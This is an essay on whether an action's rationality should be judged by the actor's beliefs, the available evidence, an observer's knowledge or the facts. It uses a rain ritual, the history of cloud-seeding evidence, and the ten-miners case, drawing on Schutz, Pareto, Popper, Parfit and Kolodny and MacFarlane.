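# Whose knowledge decides whether an action is rational: the actor's, the observer's, and the case of AI systems

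## The problem, shown by a rain ritual and cloud seeding

In ordinary speech, and in most of decision theory, an action is rational when it is a sensible way for someone to get what they want, given what they believe about the world. But the person who acts and the person who judges the action rarely know the same things. A driver heading for a closed bridge looks foolish to someone who has heard the traffic news, until that person learns that the driver hasn't heard it. Philosophers and social theorists have long disagreed about whose knowledge should count. The same question now arises for AI systems, which often act on quite different information from what their users and developers have.

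The *actor* is the person or system whose action someone wants to explain, predict or judge. The *observer* is the one explaining, predicting or judging it, and may know more than the actor, less, or different things. The actor's *stock of knowledge* is everything the actor believes and can draw on when acting, including false beliefs and the options the actor knows about. A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. *Instrumental rationality* means choosing the means that best serve one's ends, given certain beliefs, but this definition doesn't specify whose beliefs.

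### A village that needs rain

Suppose a village needs one good rain to bring in a harvest worth 100 (all numbers here are invented). The villagers have a rain ritual that costs 5. They put the chance of rain at 0.3 without the ritual and 0.5 with it. An observer from elsewhere agrees about the harvest, the cost and the 0.3, but thinks the ritual has no effect on the weather. The observer also knows about cloud seeding, the release of particles into a cloud so that it drops more rain or snow, and believes it would raise the chance of rain from 0.30 to 0.33 at a cost of 2.

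To value an option, multiply the worth of the harvest by the chance of rain and subtract the cost:

| Option | By the villagers' beliefs | By the observer's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Hold the ritual | 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45 | 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25 |
| Seed the clouds | (unknown to them) | 0.33 × 100 − 2 = 31 |

By their own beliefs, the villagers gain 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15 from the ritual. By the observer's beliefs, they lose 5. Both calculations are correct, and both apply the same rule to the same end. The only number they disagree on about the ritual is the 0.5. Little doubt is needed to reverse the observer's verdict. An observer with a credence of 0.3 that the villagers are right, and 0.7 that the ritual has no effect, would expect to gain 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1 and should join in.

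The observer would seed the clouds, for a gain of 1, and may feel that the villagers should have done the same. This is a different sort of complaint, because the villagers have never heard of seeding. They could not have chosen it, however carefully they compared the options they knew about.

The comparison of these two rainmakers comes from *Common-Sense and Scientific Interpretation of Human Action*, a 1953 essay by Alfred Schutz, a social theorist who studied how people make sense of each other's actions. Schutz holds that a Hopi performing a rain dance and a modern meteorologist scattering silver iodide over clouds both act rationally from their own points of view. He adds that a meteorologist of twenty years earlier would have called both non-rational. The passage appears in the essay's Lithuanian edition, *Sveikas protas ir žmogaus veiklos mokslinė interpretacija*, which spells his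 name Šiucas.

According to Schutz, people's problems and their sense of what is relevant come from their own biographies, so an actor's stock of knowledge is bound to differ from an observer's. He argues that a strictly rational choice would require clear and distinct knowledge of the starting situation, of the end and how it fits with the actor's other ends, and of the available means, including how using them would affect other plans. He also holds that even the simplest plan involves a choice, because the actor could always refrain, which is why the table has a "do nothing" row. Schutz concludes that everyday action is at best partly rational. The villagers' two credences are therefore a drastic simplification of what any real actor draws on.

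One way to try to settle the dispute is to bring in a better-informed judge, roughly as the sociologist Vilfredo Pareto did. Schutz reports in a footnote that Pareto counted an action as logical only if it connected means to ends both for the actor and for people with wider knowledge, such as scientists. The ritual fails that test. But Schutz's remark about the earlier meteorologist raises a problem for the test, because scientists also rely on a stock of knowledge that changes. Cloud seeding is a good example of how much it can change.

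### What observers have known about cloud seeding

Before 1946 a meteorologist had decent grounds to dismiss anyone who claimed to make rain. Invention & Technology's *Weather On Demand* compares meteorologists' view of rainmaking, from the mid-1800s on, to astronomers' view of astrology. Then Vincent Schaefer, a researcher at General Electric, put dry ice into a freezer and watched a miniature cloud form and snowflakes fall. Some months later, according to Time's *Weather*, he and Irving Langmuir dropped dry ice from a plane into a real cloud and set off the same process. Clouds often contain "supercooled" droplets, which stay liquid below the freezing point. Dry ice is cold enough to freeze them, and the resulting crystals grow into snowflakes and fall. Further research found that the droplets also freeze on particles of silver iodide, according to the Water Resources Research Center's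 *Weather Modification, a.k.a Cloud Seeding, a Technology Whose Time Has Come*.

The freezer experiment is easy to repeat, but it is much harder to find out whether seeding brings down more water than would have fallen anyway. In 1948 the US Weather Bureau dropped dry ice and silver iodide into clouds over Ohio and got no significant rain. Time's *Weather or Not* reports Langmuir's reply that the Bureau had picked the wrong clouds and greatly overseeded them. He may have been right, but the same kind of defence could be made after almost any failed trial, including a failed ritual. In 1957 the council of the American Meteorological Society summed up the evidence as "Not proven", as Scientific American's *Meteorologists Rain on Cloud-Seeding Parade* (1957) reports. So when Schutz offered the seeding meteorologist as an example of rational action in 1953, he was describing one side of an unresolved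 dispute among meteorologists.

The US government still spent about $68 million on research in fiscal year 1978, in 2024 dollars, but by the 1980s it had cut the funding because the results were inconclusive, according to *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), an assessment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency. States and private operators continued seeding.

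In 2003 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Critical Issues in Weather Modification Research* and called for a coordinated national research program. The report found "still no convincing scientific proof" that weather modification works, as quoted in a reply by Cotton, Marler and colleagues (2004) for the Weather Modification Association. The Council accepted that some cases gave strong indications of an effect, but nobody had tested that evidence for significance and reproducibility. It judged only the proof and did not estimate the size of any effect. Cotton and colleagues were very disappointed, and complained in particular that the review of winter seeding over mountains was extremely short. That complaint now seems fairly reasonable, since the best evidence later came from winter mountain clouds.

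During SNOWIE, a 2017 field campaign in Idaho, researchers watched ice crystals form in supercooled cloud after seeding and fall to the mountain surface. NCAR, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, billed the campaign's first paper as the first quantifiable observation of cloud seeding. Until then, estimates of the additional snowfall had ranged from zero to 50%, the lead scientist Katja Friedrich told the University of Colorado Boulder (2020).

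Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues (2020) then used radar and snow gauges to work out how much snow seeding produced, in *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding* ("orographic" clouds form where hills or mountains push air upwards). The gauges measured increases of 0.05 to 0.3 millimetres. Seeding for 20 minutes yielded a total of 100 acre-feet of water (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot), 86 minutes yielded 196, and 24 minutes yielded 275. The yield per minute ranged from about 2 to 11 acre-feet, so the total depended heavily on something other than how long the seeding lasted.

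Friedrich and colleagues noted in a conference summary that no natural precipitation was falling from the clouds they measured. Little besides seeding could therefore explain the snow, but the result leaves open how much seeding adds to a storm that is already snowing.

GAO's December 2024 assessment called the benefits of cloud seeding "unproven" on its summary page and gave estimates of additional precipitation ranging from 0 to 20%. A randomized study in Wyoming found an average increase of 3% over 118 cases, which the researchers could not statistically distinguish from zero. A study of North Dakota's program from 1977 to 2018 also found a 3% increase, with no conclusive effect in seven of its nine cases. Many publications quote 5 to 15%, usually without mentioning the uncertainty. Percentages can also mislead because they depend on how much precipitation was expected without seeding.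 An extra 0.2 inches is a 200% increase if 0.1 inches was expected, but only 20% if 1 inch was expected.

Newer evidence has not settled whether cloud seeding works. In *Weather Modification* (2026), GAO audited the federal database of seeding reports and estimated that 78% of operators' initial reports contained at least one error. It warned that incomplete reporting may hamper studies of whether seeding works. Researchers in Utah spent last winter on what is probably the state's largest seeding study, and they expect the analysis to take at least two years. Meanwhile, a state meteorologist puts the long-term increase from seeding at 6 to 12%, according to FOX 13 News' *New cloud seeding study over northern Wasatch Range likely the largest in state history*.

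The boldest claims come from Rainmaker, a company that sells cloud seeding. In April, Rainmaker (2026) announced that it had found 82 "unambiguous" radar signatures of its own seeding in Oregon and Utah, amounting to over 143 million gallons of water, or roughly 440 acre-feet. That is less than the three SNOWIE events produced together, though the company believes it is only a small part of what it generated. In August, Rainmaker's *Validation Report* (2026) claimed another 45 to 65 acre-feet from seven drone missions in Alaska, using a method similar to SNOWIE's. The Alaskan result may be more interesting because the company seeded clouds that were already precipitating. But both figures come from the company, which has an obvious stake in them.

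Real estimates concern the amount of precipitation, not the chance of rain, so they apply only loosely to the village story. If a given percentage is treated as a proportional increase in the 0.30 chance of rain, seeding is worthwhile for the observer only when the increase is above about 6.7%. The observer loses 1.1 at Wyoming's 3% and gains 4 at the top of GAO's range, while the Utah figures give results from −0.2 to +1.6. An observer who had read the 2003 review and given a credence of 0.5 to seeding working as hoped, and 0.5 to no effect, would have expected a net result of 0.5 × 3 − 2 = −0.5. The same person with the same ends would be right to seed or right to abstain, depending on the year and on what they had read.

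Whether seeding is rational also depends on the actor's ends. The Salt Lake Tribune's *As the West dries up, more companies are promising they can make it rain* (2026) attributes the millions that Utah and other states are spending partly to new data and partly to desperation for water. If the harvest is worth 300 instead of 100, even a 3% increase makes seeding worthwhile, because the gain is 0.009 × 300 − 2 = 0.7. So a state that pays for seeding and an auditor who calls it unproven can agree on the evidence.

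Schutz observes that when our own plan fails, we look back at what we knew when we made it. We may blame ourselves for misjudging the circumstances or failing to foresee what came next, but we don't conclude that we acted unreasonably. People seem less generous about other people's failed plans.

### Guiding, assessing, and explaining or predicting

Part of the confusion comes from the word "rational". In *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez separates three tasks people use the word for. This description follows the review by the decision theorist Buchak (2009).

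One task is to guide action, which means finding the best of the options the actor believes it has, given its own beliefs and desires. The villagers compare 45 with 30 and choose the ritual. The observer's 31 for seeding cannot guide them, because they don't know they can seed clouds.

Another task is assessing action. The assessor asks whether the actor reasoned its way to the best option, and also whether it set up the problem properly in the first place: whether it identified the available acts, ranked the outcomes acceptably and judged correctly how acts lead to outcomes. Kibble, in *Communication Breakdown*, a paper on rationality in philosophy and AI, includes the quality of the actor's information-gathering. An assessor can therefore ask where the villagers' 0.5 came from, or whether they could have found out about seeding. (The assessor still has to choose a yardstick: the actor's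 beliefs, the actor's evidence, the observer's beliefs or the facts.)

The remaining task is to explain or predict action. The observer looks for beliefs and desires that would make sense of what the actor does. Nobody can inspect these directly, so the observer has to infer them from behaviour by assuming that the actor is rational. In a passage quoted in Embree's *Cultural Anthropology in Schutzian Perspective*, Schutz points out that an anthropologist who records only the outward movements of a ceremony cannot tell preparation for war from a dance in honour of a god. In the village, an observer who predicts from the right-hand column of the table will wrongly expect no ritual. An observer who uses the 0.5 will predict correctly what the villagers do, whether or not that figure is true.

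Bermúdez argues that no single theory can do all of this, and an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows one reason why. They asked people to imagine a disease threatening 600 lives. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, people tended to take the certain option. When it was between losing 400 lives for certain and a one-third chance of losing none, they tended to gamble. The two choices differ only in wording. To predict the answers, you have to know which wording people saw, but someone assessing the answers may well insist that the wording should make no difference.

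A similar problem arises when preferences change over time. Suppose someone wants to go to a bar without drinking, but knows that she will want a drink once she is there. The best plan for the whole evening may be to go and keep her resolution not to drink. At the bar, though, she can act only on her present preferences, and her earlier resolution may no longer give her a reason to refuse. *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory* (Bermudez 2010) describes this as a clash of perspectives, in which sticking to the plan looks compelling from the standpoint of the whole evening, but decision theory cannot guide her from that standpoint.

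Bermúdez goes further and holds that the tasks depend on each other, so a theory that fails at one fails at all. He thinks a standard for assessing choices has force only because people can use it to make choices. Buchak accepts most of the case against a single all-purpose theory but finds this last claim puzzling, and her objection seems right. Bermúdez's own argument assumes that assessors have information the deliberating actor lacks, and that they judge things the actor cannot deliberate about, such as how the actor framed the problem. If assessors can do this, the standard they use must get its force from something other than its use in deliberation.

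Buchak also sketches a way to keep the link between assessing and guiding, which is to judge actors only by what they do with the facts available to them. This makes the notion of rationality weaker and more actor-relative. Missing an available option would then count as some failing other than irrationality. That seems correct for villagers who have never heard of silver iodide, but less so when the actor could easily have found out.

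## Four standards for judging one action

Judging actors only by what they do with the "available" facts leaves open which facts those are. The choice matters in an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams finds it odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, and more natural to say that he has no reason to but thinks he does. If he does drink it, his desire and his belief explain the act in the ordinary way, and he is rational relative to his false belief. On this view, people can be rational in doing something they have no reason to do.

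Now suppose that the liquid smells of petrol, but the man is too eager for his drink to notice, and that a friend who saw someone rinse out the bottle thinks it contains water. Everyone agrees about what the man wants. By his own beliefs, drinking is sensible. His evidence counts heavily against it, because he could smell the petrol if he paid attention. By the friend's beliefs, drinking would be harmless but pointless, though in fact it is dangerous.

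### The four formulas

Each of these verdicts comes from a different standard, but the underlying rule is the same. Let V(a, s) be the value, by the actor's own ends, of doing act a in state s of the world, and let t be the true state. The expected value of an act is the sum (Σ), over all possible states, of its value in each state times the probability of that state.

| Standard | The best act has the highest | Source of the probabilities |
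|---|---|---|
| Belief-relative | Σ B(s) × V(a, s) | B: the actor's credences |
| Evidence-relative | Σ E(s) × V(a, s) | E: what the actor's evidence supports, whatever the actor believes |
| Observer-relative | Σ O(s) × V(a, s) | O: the observer's credences, which may be mistaken |
| Fact-relative | V(a, t) | None, because only the true state counts |

The actor's ends stay the same in every row. If the observer also substituted different ends, a disagreement about facts would get mixed up with one about what is worth having.

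The result also depends on which acts are compared. The belief-relative standard compares only the acts the actor knows about, so the villagers pass it without seeding any clouds. The fact-relative standard is harsh because it compares every act that was really possible and judges each by how it would actually have turned out. If rain was coming anyway, the villagers' best act was to do nothing, even if the ritual works exactly as well as they believe. This standard also counts every losing bet as a mistake, however good the odds were.

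### Earlier versions of the distinction

In Vilfredo Pareto's *Treatise on General Sociology* (1916), Greek sailors row their ship and sacrifice to Poseidon for a safe voyage. The sailors see both as logical means of navigation. Only rowing passes Pareto's test for logical action, because people with wider knowledge don't think the sacrifice works.

Pareto sorts actions by whether they have a logical end "objectively" and whether they have one "subjectively". The sacrifice has one only subjectively, while most animal instincts have one only objectively, as when a wasp stocks its nest with paralysed prey for young it will never see. Some actions have both and still don't count as logical, because their result differs from what the actor intended. For these, Pareto asks whether the actor would have accepted the real result if he had known about it.

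Pareto uses "objectively" to mean according to the best-informed observers so far, so his standard is observer-relative rather than fact-relative. He writes that all human knowledge is subjective, and that if people discovered that sacrifices to Poseidon did help ships along, they would have to reclassify the sacrifices. In the terms used here, a logical action has to meet both the belief-relative and the observer-relative standards.

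Better-informed experts can replace earlier ones, as in Schutz's example of the meteorologists. For this reason, the sociologist Raymond Boudon (2013) concludes in *Les actions « logiques » et « non-logiques » selon Pareto* that an action is logical or non-logical only relative to a state of knowledge, a conclusion Pareto did not draw.

He also finds a gap in Pareto's reasoning. Pareto explains the rowing by the sailors' reasons, but he explains the sacrifice by unobservable "sentiments" because the belief behind it is false. But people can have reasons for false beliefs too. The chemist Joseph Priestley had reasons to believe in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and nobody explains his chemistry by hidden sentiments. Boudon seems right, because an observer who finds that an action fails the observer-relative standard has not yet learned anything about what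 caused it.

Max Weber separated these questions more sharply. He distinguished subjectively rational action, in which the actor chooses means he believes suit his ends, from objectively correct action, in which the means do suit them. Boudon quotes Weber's remark that the sparks from rubbing wood are as "magical" an effect as the rain from a rainmaker. An observer who knows that motion can turn into heat sees fire-making as a technique and rainmaking as a superstition. The fire-maker lacks that knowledge, so the two may look much the same to him.

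Rationality is central to Weber's *Economy and Society*, as Jon Elster notes in *Rationality, economy, and society*, and correctness still has a use there. To explain a military campaign, Weber suggests working out what the commanders would have done, given their ends, if they had adequate knowledge of the circumstances. The historian can then ask where and why the real campaign differed. This method uses the observer's knowledge as a standard of comparison without assuming that the commanders had it.

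Karl Popper has a similar procedure for explaining failures. In *The Rationality Principle* (1967), he proposes that social scientists build a model of the actor's situation, including the actor's aims and knowledge, and then assume that the actor does what is appropriate to it. He considers an objection based on Winston Churchill's remark that wars are never won, only lost through incompetence. Popper replies that incompetent commanders misread their situation, but usually act in a way that fits the situation as they see it. To explain what they did, the historian needs a wider view that includes theirs, and must show how their narrower view led them to act.

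In *Models, Instruments, and Truth*, a fuller version of the argument, Popper adds the situation as the actor could have seen it, and perhaps ought to have seen it. He therefore has rough counterparts of the fact-relative, belief-relative and evidence-relative standards, but he does not separately account for an observer who is wrong.

Popper's readers disagree about which situation his principle refers to. Miller (2012), in *The Rationality Principle Idealized*, takes it to be the objective one. Lagueux (1993), in *Popper and the Rationality Principle*, thinks Popper means the situation as the actor sees it, and supports this with two of Popper's examples. In the first, a pedestrian jumps out of the way of a car and collides with a cyclist he hasn't seen, but his jump suits the situation as he sees it. In the second, as Lagueux describes it, a flustered driver keeps trying to squeeze into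 a parking space that he can see is too small, so his action doesn't suit even his own view of the situation.

The driver's case shows that the belief-relative standard doesn't excuse everyone, though it can seem to. It doesn't excuse him unless someone adds a further desire, such as a need to blow off steam. Lagueux raises this possibility and admits that the line between the two cases is hard to draw. If an observer may add desires without limit, any action can meet the standard, and the standard no longer separates rational actions from irrational ones.

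Moral philosophers had long distinguished what people ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given their information. Derek Parfit draws finer distinctions in *On What Matters*. As The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* explains, he defines several senses of "wrong" in terms of the ordinary one. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be ordinarily wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be ordinarily wrong supposing the actor's beliefs about those facts were true. The evidence-relative sense uses the beliefs that the available evidence gives the actor decisive reasons to hold, whether or not she holds them. "Ought" has the same three senses. Someone who snatches a sweet from a baby for fun, not knowing that it is poisoned, acts wrongly in the belief-relative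 sense, though she saves the baby's life. Someone who leaves a baby with a sweet marked as poisonous, because she fails to draw the obvious conclusion, acts wrongly in the evidence-relative sense.

Parfit's definitions depend on what would be wrong if certain beliefs were true, which makes them awkward to apply to degrees of belief. Someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails has no belief about which side will come up that could turn out true. The formulas work without such a belief because they give weight to both possibilities.

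The Philosophers' Magazine also considers keeping a single sense of "wrong" and asking what would be wrong *given* her beliefs, *given* her evidence, or *given* what we know even if she doesn't. The last is the observer's question, which Parfit's three senses leave out. The article rejects this approach on the grounds that "given only" doesn't make sense. For example, whether she ought to keep a promise can't be settled given only that she made it, because it also depends on whether someone forced her to, and no possible world contains a promise and nothing else. This objection seems weaker against the formulas, because a full set of probabilities covers whether anyone forced her as well as whether she promised. But assuming a full set is somewhat unrealistic, since few people have a credence about everything that might matter.

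### Ten miners and two shafts

The standard test case comes from Donald Regan by way of Parfit. In the version that the philosophers Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) discuss in *Ifs and Oughts*, ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and flood water is coming. There are enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone. Blocking the wrong one sends all the water to the miners, who drown. If nobody blocks either shaft, both fill halfway and only the lowest miner dies. Suppose that each location is equally likely:

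| Act | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 9 |

The rescuers should clearly block neither shaft. But they are certain that this is not actually the best act, because blocking one of the shafts would save all ten, though they don't know which one.

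In this version the rescuers believe what their evidence supports, so the belief-relative and evidence-relative standards agree. The two standards can disagree if we add a few mistakes to the example. Suppose the miners are in A. The foreman is 95% sure of this without good grounds, and the evidence still supports only 50%. A visiting engineer has misheard a radio message and is 98% sure that the miners are in B.

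| Standard | Probability of A | Block A | Block B | Block neither | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-relative (foreman) | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 | Block A |
| Evidence-relative | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | Block neither |
| Observer-relative (engineer) | 0.02 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 9 | Block B |
| Fact-relative | (true state is A) | 10 | 0 | 9 | Block A |

Blocking A is better than blocking neither only for someone whose credence in A is above 0.9. The foreman's credence is just above that, and his beliefs match the facts only by luck.

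Kolodny and MacFarlane use the original case to set up a paradox. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B. Yet the rescuers ought to block neither.

*Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) resists the further claim that they objectively ought to block *a* shaft. Someone who sets out to do that might block the wrong one, which would be worse than leaving both open. So even the fact-relative standard has to be applied to a specific act, because blocking A can be the best thing to do even when "block a shaft" is terrible advice.

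### The better-informed adviser

Suppose the rescuer concludes, "I ought to block neither shaft", and an adviser who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block A." Both remarks seem appropriate. But if the adviser is really disagreeing with the rescuer, it is hard to say what "ought" means.

Objectivists hold that people ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known or unknown. On this view, the adviser is right and the rescuer is wrong. This is the easiest way to explain the advice, but it gives little guidance to a rescuer who has no adviser.

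The philosopher G. E. Moore offered objectivists a partial answer: people may be justified in claiming that they ought to do something if it is probably the best act. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that this cannot justify blocking neither shaft in the mine case, because the rescuers know that blocking neither is not the best act. Moore's answer can also justify dangerous acts. At a blind country crossroads, there is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably the best act, but a driver still ought to slow down.

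Allan Gibbard, whom they quote, explains that facts of this kind only rank the acts, while a sensible choice under uncertainty also depends on how much better one act is than another. Suppose that in the mine case, leaving both shafts open would save four miners instead of nine. Wherever the miners are, blocking the correct shaft is still best, blocking neither is second, and blocking the wrong one is worst. But blocking one shaft at random now saves five miners in expectation, so it beats blocking neither.

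Peter Graham, in *In Defense of Objectivism about Moral Obligation* (2010), accepts that a conscientious rescuer would block neither and denies that this refutes objectivism. On his view, blocking neither is wrong, but not very seriously, while drowning all ten would be very seriously wrong. Conscientious people care about how serious their wrongs might be, as well as about doing what they ought, so they will sometimes knowingly do something slightly wrong to avoid risking something much worse.

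This makes objectivism consistent with the right choice in the mine by bringing back, as part of conscientiousness, both the probabilities and how far apart the outcomes are in value. The rescuer still needs an expected-value calculation, or something very close to one, to choose, and the objectivist's "ought" no longer refers to what guides that choice.

Perspectivists make "ought" depend on the actor's perspective, so that it can guide the actor. They generally mean the actor's evidence or reasons, not just the actor's beliefs. Michael Zimmerman defended objectivism before cases like the mine changed his mind. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), he holds that people ought to do what is best in prospect, given the evidence available to them. Errol Lord holds in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018) that what people ought to do depends on the reasons they possess. A person possesses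 a reason only when she is in a position to know the relevant fact and knows how to act on it. Both accounts imply that the rescuer ought to block neither.

The adviser's reply is harder for them. The obvious response is that hearing the advice changes the rescuer's evidence. Benjamin Kiesewetter develops a version of this in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (2011), arguing that what an actor ought to do depends on the evidence she will have when the time comes to act. If the rescuer is about to learn where the miners are, she ought to block A when that time comes, and the adviser can tell her so.

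Kolodny and MacFarlane raise two objections to simpler versions of this response. First, they treat the exchange as two compatible claims about different times or different bodies of evidence, so the adviser's "No" doesn't contradict anything the rescuer said. Second, they make the truth of his advice depend on whether she trusts him. Suppose the rescuer has good reason to think that the adviser is malicious, and he knows this. His words won't give her knowledge of where the miners are, so on this account his advice is false and he knows it. But surely he can still reasonably believe that she ought to block A.

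Kiesewetter's emphasis on the time of action answers the first objection better, because the rescuer's remark was also about what to do when the water arrives. It doesn't obviously help with the second. A perspectivist could accept that the distrusted adviser's claim is false, and add that his real aim is to convey where the miners are. That concession seems tolerable, since someone in the adviser's position would probably do better to argue about the miners' location than about what the rescuer ought to do.

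Another way out is to give "ought" two senses, so that the rescuer talks about her evidence while the adviser talks about the facts. This leaves them talking past each other, and two senses turn out to be too few. Kolodny and MacFarlane change the case to show this. The new adviser doesn't know where the miners are, but he understands the water better than the rescuer does. He can see that a wall will collapse if she leaves both shafts open, and that her sandbags at A will eventually give way and let half of the water into each shaft. By his knowledge, the numbers of survivors are:

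| Act | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected number saved at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The adviser tells her that she ought to block A, which makes sense only by the observer-relative standard. Blocking A is not in fact the best act, because blocking B or blocking neither would save all ten. It is also not the best act by the rescuer's evidence, because she doesn't know about the wall. More cases like this would call for more senses of "ought", which the philosopher Frank Jackson called an "annoying profusion of oughts".

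According to contextualists, whose evidence counts depends on the conversation. The relevant evidence might be everything the rescuer and the adviser know between them, for example. But advice can also come from people nobody has thought of. In Kolodny and MacFarlane's example, physicists running an experiment in a neighbouring shaft happen to hear sounds from shaft A. If the relevant evidence includes everything that possible advisers might know, the rescuer no longer has good grounds for thinking she ought to block neither shaft, and contextualism faces the same problem as objectivism.

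Kolodny and MacFarlane instead make the truth of an "ought" claim depend on an *information state*, the set of ways the world could be, given what is known. In related work, including MacFarlane's *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), the information that matters is what the person assessing the claim knows. "I ought to block neither" is true when the rescuer assesses it and false when the adviser does. They disagree about the same claim, and the rescuer should retract it once she learns where the miners are.

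This also deals with the paradox. To evaluate "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A", we add their being in A to the information and then look for the best act. That act is blocking A, so the conditional is true. But the miners may be in A without the rescuers' information including it, so the rescuers can't infer that they ought to block A. Kolodny and MacFarlane accept that *modus ponens*, the rule that takes you from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", is therefore not universally valid.

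That is a lot to give up over one imagined case about ten miners, so they point to other counterexamples. One, from Vann McGee, concerns the 1980 US presidential election, in which Ronald Reagan and John Anderson were the two Republicans running. Before the vote, it was true that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. A Republican did win. But it was presumably false that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because the Democrat, Jimmy Carter, was far ahead of Anderson.

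The account has to define the best outcome carefully. The best possible outcomes are those in which the rescuer happens to block the right shaft, and a rule based only on those would require her to gamble. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests scoring each possible world by the expected value of the act performed in it. A world in which she blocks A and saves everyone then scores only 5, because that was the act's expected value on her information. With expected value restored, relativism looks much like the observer-relative standard.

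There is one important difference. Kolodny and MacFarlane's information states contain only what is known, because they think that a mere difference in belief cannot change what anyone ought to do. The engineer who misheard the radio has a strong opinion but no extra knowledge, so his information still favours blocking neither. (They note that much of the framework could use probabilities instead.)

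Relativism seems to fit advice better than it fits judgements made afterwards. Suppose the rescuers block neither shaft and nine miners survive. An investigator then learns that all ten were in A. If the investigator's information counts, the claim that the rescuers ought to have blocked neither shaft is false, even though nobody could reasonably have expected more of them. An adviser who knows more than the rescuers can still help them save the tenth miner, but the investigator learns where the miners were too late to change anything. The relativist can reply that an inquiry should instead ask whether the rescuers acted rationally.

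That reply points to a difference between "ought" and "rational". The adviser can naturally tell the rescuer, "No, you ought to block A," but not "No, it is irrational of you to leave both shafts open," at least until the rescuer has heard where the miners are and has reason to believe it. The adviser can correct her conclusion without finding fault in how she reached it. So the adviser argument gives good grounds for thinking that what an actor ought to do can depend on facts she doesn't know, but it doesn't show that what is rational for her can depend on them too.

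### Ignorance and wishful thinking

The belief-relative standard has trouble with actors who could have known better. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who blinds a premature baby with too much oxygen because he hasn't read the journal issue that would have warned him. The treatment makes sense given what he believes. Smith separates the earlier failure to learn, which she calls the "benighting" act, from the later act done in ignorance, and asks whether blame for the first carries over to the second.

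The same separation helps with judging rationality. Suppose the foreman has no opinion about where the miners are, but has a telephone that might reach them. He thinks it has a 50% chance of working, and trying it has no downside. If he calls, he can expect to save 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5 miners. If he doesn't call, he can expect to save 9 by blocking neither shaft. Not calling is therefore irrational by his own beliefs. But once he has failed to call, blocking neither shaft is still sensible.

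It seems better to fault him for not calling and leave the probabilities for his later act unchanged. The evidence-relative standard could instead fault him by counting all the evidence he could have collected. Courts do something like this when they ask what a reasonable person would have found out. But a call would have told him that the miners were in A, so his best act by this standard would be to block A, which would be reckless for a man who hasn't called.

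The foreman is harder to judge if he doesn't know about the telephone because he skipped a safety briefing. We then have to judge his decision to skip it, and he may have sincerely believed the briefing was a waste of time. Zimmerman argues that blame for an act done in ignorance has to trace back to something the person did while aware that it was wrong. If Zimmerman is right, blameworthy ignorance is quite rare. Likewise, by the belief-relative standard, the foreman did nothing wrong if every earlier choice fit his beliefs at the time. By the evidence-relative standard, he may still have been at fault, for example if previous briefings had obviously been useful.

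Wishful belief is harder still, because the actor may have all the evidence he needs. W. K. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) imagines a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe. He stifles his doubts, persuades himself that it is safe and sends it to sea with its passengers. The ship sinks, and Clifford holds him guilty of their deaths, however sincere his belief, because his evidence gave him no right to it. Clifford adds that the owner would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since the outcome doesn't change how he treated the evidence.

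The foreman in the table may be in the same position. Perhaps he is 95% sure the crew is in A because he sent them there himself and can't bear the thought that he has lost track of them. Given his beliefs, he should block A, even though on his evidence this would reduce the expected number of survivors from 9 to 5. If he loses his nerve and leaves both shafts open, he does what his evidence supports but fails the belief-relative standard, which seems like the wrong verdict.

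A distinction that Kolodny and MacFarlane credit to John Broome makes this less troubling. "If you believe P, you ought to act on P" may mean only that you ought not to both believe P and fail to act on it, rather than that the belief itself makes acting on it right. The foreman can meet this requirement by blocking A or by giving up his confidence in A. On this reading, failing the belief-relative standard shows that his beliefs and his action don't fit together, but not which of them should change.

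Popper adds a test for the belief. He thinks that rationality as a personal attitude means being ready to correct one's beliefs in response to events, arguments and other people's opinions. Someone who won't change a view is not rational in this sense, even if the view happens to match the best opinion of the day. Popper allows that people can have understandable motives for holding on to such a view, such as fear of losing something they have based their whole life on. The foreman's confidence could therefore give him peace of mind and still be a terrible basis for a rescue.

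A second foreman is just as sure of A, but because a deputy who is nearly always right has told him so. An observer who wants to predict what the two foremen will do can treat them alike, since both will block A. To tell them apart, an observer has to ask about their evidence and know how reliable the deputy is. An outsider who has never met the deputy may well take the second foreman for a wishful thinker too.

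## Whether an outsider can call a rain ritual irrational

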